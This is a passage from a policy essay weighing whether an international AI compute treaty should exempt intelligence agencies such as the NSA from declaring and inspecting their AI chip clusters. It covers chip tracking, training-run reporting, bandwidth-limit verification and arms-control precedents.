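An exemption would also interfere with tracking new chips. Under the draft, monitors follow each AI chip from the factory until it is installed in a declared cluster. If an intelligence agency could take delivery without declaring where the chips went, smugglers and covert projects could pass off their own purchases as the agency's. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programmes mostly buy chips through traceable channels, so if monitors recorded deliveries but not destinations, they would still learn roughly how many chips the agency had bought.

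A much higher limit would remove most of the conflict. Baker and colleagues use thousands of AI chips as their working definition of a large cluster, but say it may be practical to check only clusters with hundreds of thousands. They count chips at several sites together if one organisation controls them. Utah and the computing center at Fort Meade could together run about 125,000 H100-equivalents if all 125 megawatts of their power went to accelerators. At a limit of 200,000, neither site would have to be declared, and the treaty would not need to mention intelligence. But every other organisation could also keep an undeclared cluster of that size, so the limit would be useless for enforcing a ban at 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

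### The same exemption for every state

American negotiators could hardly demand an exemption for the NSA and refuse one to China's intelligence services. Russia, Britain, France, India and Israel would probably ask for one too. If five states each exempted one site at Utah's ceiling of 65,000 H100-equivalents, 325,000 would be outside the system.

The exemption would probably be a bad trade for Washington. Because China publishes much less about its sites than the United States does, the United States would lose more information from declarations than China would. An official who considers only what the exemption protects at Fort Meade will overlook this loss.

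Governments would also have a reason to claim the exemption for other computing sites. A state could transfer a commercial cluster to its intelligence service on paper, or place an office of the service inside an AI company's data center. Negotiators could limit this by listing the exempt sites by name, but the list would confirm the locations agencies wanted to hide. They could instead cap the number of exempt chips, but inspectors would then have to count the chips at those sites to verify compliance.

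Suspicion would do damage even if nobody cheated. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary declarations partly because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Writing in November 2025, they thought that large secret government AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build them as they came to see AI as strategically important. An exemption would make it hard for either country to check whether the other had such a facility, and each might build one because it expected the other to have one.

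### Whether intelligence computing is still separate from AI

An exemption would be easier to defend if intelligence agencies used their computers only for work unrelated to AI. Scher and colleagues mention this possibility when they explain why some sites might deserve lighter checks. It still holds for disks that store intercepts and custom chips that test keys, but agencies increasingly use accelerators for AI.

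CoreWeave and Leidos are planning a classified cloud that would let American intelligence agencies train AI models as well as use existing ones. The plan does not show how much training the NSA will do, but an agency that may train models on rented accelerators cannot credibly argue that its accelerators are irrelevant to an AI treaty.

Codebreaking has moved closer to AI. The September factoring record used the kind of chip that also trains AI models, and an AI model found the attack on HAWK. An agency that breaks codes now has a strong reason to want the best AI models, and perhaps to train its own on secret material. An inspector could not tell a codebreaking hall from an AI hall by looking at the chips.

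Public spending figures do not show where the division lies. The Pentagon's military intelligence request for 2027 rose by nearly half, but the published total does not separate out AI spending. The new facility planned at Camp Williams could contain accelerators, data storage or offices. The budget increase and the facility are consistent with a large expansion of AI work, but also with many other explanations.

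The agencies' best argument against the draft concerns training. A state must report any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations in advance, and one modern rack of 72 accelerators could perform that many in less than a day. The report must include all the training code and data. The technical body's staff can examine the data under supervision, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. If the NSA wanted to train a speech model on intercepted telephone calls, it would have to let foreign officials examine the calls.

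Those calls would reveal whom the NSA listens to and by what route, and disclosures of this kind have led governments to change their ciphers. The drafters anticipate that training data may be classified, so they require access logs and protection against copying. These measures would not help much, because an inspector who recognised a general's voice would learn that the general was being monitored without copying anything.

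The NSA would therefore have good reason to seek different rules for its training data. It could ask for the data to be tested in the kind of neutral facility that Harack and colleagues describe, or agree not to train large models and only run existing ones. It could do either without hiding how many chips it owns.

### Agencies as the treaty's verifiers

Intelligence agencies can object that a treaty would depend on them. Scher and colleagues expect states to check one another by national technical means, which in the draft include intercepts and cyber operations as well as satellites. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence as one of six layers of verification, any of which might detect a violation if the others failed.

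Past nuclear investigations support the agencies' case. The International Atomic Energy Agency used satellite images and documents from member states to investigate Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. It also sought a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium. An international body would struggle to replace such sources. Baker and colleagues point out that states have spent decades building these capabilities, and that letting an international agency spy would expose every member to a new risk.

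If a declaration led China to protect the messages that the NSA reads, the United States could therefore become worse at detecting Chinese violations. But the earlier calculations suggest that disclosing the number of accelerators would have this effect mainly on governments that still use obsolete keys. A Chinese ministry hiding a forbidden AI project would be foolish to protect it with 1024-bit RSA, and it would expect American surveillance regardless of what was declared.

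The objection also addresses only half of the problem, because the NSA can help Washington decide whether China is complying but cannot reassure China about the NSA's own data centers. China would have to rely on its own intelligence, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states may be unable to gather intelligence on work inside a rival's military facilities. Exempting intelligence sites would remove declarations where spying is least able to replace them.

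Harack and colleagues doubt that espionage and cyber operations could give a state reliable, continuing knowledge of everything a rival's data centers compute. They see intelligence mainly as a check on whether declarations are correct and complete, but an exempt site would have no declaration to check.

The draft's rules on national technical means would also be hard to combine with an exemption. Each state promises not to interfere with the others' collection and not to use deliberate concealment that impedes it. Under a literal reading, an agency that disguised an accelerator hall to prevent China from checking it would break this promise. Lawyers would also have to decide whether ordinary encryption counted as concealment, which would matter to an agency whose work is making and breaking codes.

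### What inspectors would see

An inspector may notice things that nobody meant to disclose, while a register contains only what a state has chosen to write down. On the way to the accelerators, an inspector might pass custom codebreaking machines, and the layout of a room could show which systems exchange data. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors could match chip identifiers with a declared inventory and analyse logs of what the chips had done. At an intelligence site, the logs would reveal far more than the identifiers.

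The agencies are right that revealing how many chips a site holds is a different level of exposure from revealing what they run, and a government could accept the first without accepting the second. Arms control uses short, highly structured visits to count particular equipment, which could serve as a model. In an NSA computing hall, inspectors might confirm the number of accelerators, check that screens covered everything else, and leave without seeing a log. They would know how many chips were there but not whether the chips were training a forbidden model.

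Scher and Thiergart describe a method that could partly fill this gap without examining any data. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange updates to the whole model, while chips that run a finished model mostly receive questions and send answers, which involves much less data. To limit large-scale training while still allowing finished models to run, operators could divide the chips into small groups, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors would check the cables and switches without needing to see the computation.

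Their example uses Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B and groups of 128 chips. Ordinary training would require each group to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second. Running the model would take at most about 85 kilobytes a second, some 1.5 million times less. Cheaters could use training methods that communicate less, so the calculation also allows for a 10,000-fold reduction in the data exchanged. Training would then need about 13 megabytes a second, still roughly 150 times as much as running the model.

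Recorded speech takes up more space than text, so an agency processing it would have less margin under a bandwidth limit. An ordinary telephone call produces about 8 kilobytes a second, so a group of chips transcribing 1,000 calls at once would take in 8 megabytes a second, not far below the 13 needed for training with the lowest bandwidth requirements. But the transcripts are tiny, and training needs fast connections in both directions, so a strict limit on outgoing data might still prevent training.

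Key searches would suit the same arrangement, because each chip can test its own range of keys and report only a success. Factoring would suit it less well, because its last major stage solves an enormous system of equations and requires machines to exchange a lot of data. The NSA might have to keep the chips for that stage in a separate hall with different checks.

Proving that a hall was doing such work would be awkward. Baker and colleagues note that outsiders can quickly check the results of some computations, such as cryptocurrency mining. Factoring is also quick to check, since anyone can multiply two primes and see whether they give the original number. But the NSA would have to reveal which key it had broken, and the key's owner would then replace it.

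Limits on connections are therefore a useful compromise for some of the agencies' work, but not all of it. Scher and Thiergart call their numbers illustrative, and a determined state might hide radio links between groups unless metal enclosures blocked them. Still, the method can reduce what inspectors see while keeping the site on the register. The danger of inspection is a reason to negotiate what inspectors may do, but it does not show that declaring the site would be dangerous.

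### Whether states would sign without an exemption

The political objection is harder to answer. The United States needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and senators would surely ask the NSA whether it could accept the terms. If the agency testified that the register would expose its sources and methods, the treaty could fail. An imperfect agreement that covered nearly all commercial AI chips might be better than a strict one that never took effect.

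How much an exemption weakens a treaty depends on what the treaty is for. An agreement that required AI companies to test their most powerful models could work despite some undeclared government clusters, at least while companies owned most of the chips. Undeclared clusters would undermine a ban on training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, because a modest agency computing hall could pass that total in a few days. A broad exemption from such a ban might win votes in the Senate but also give Beijing a good reason to refuse the treaty.

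Negotiators can also offer smaller concessions than a full exemption. The draft already provides for lighter checks, and aggregate reporting and declarations like those for chemical weapons are known alternatives to listing every detail. Scher and colleagues also consider introducing the duty in stages. States would declare and centralise clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next 30 days. Utah, at its ceiling of 65,000, would fall in the second stage. That would give the NSA more time to separate its accelerators from other equipment, but a cheating state could use the delay to hide chips.

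Scher and colleagues cite the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty as a precedent for starting an agreement with what states can verify. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were harder to detect. This exception helped make the treaty possible, and the treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout. But the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for more than 25 years, which let them keep developing new warheads.
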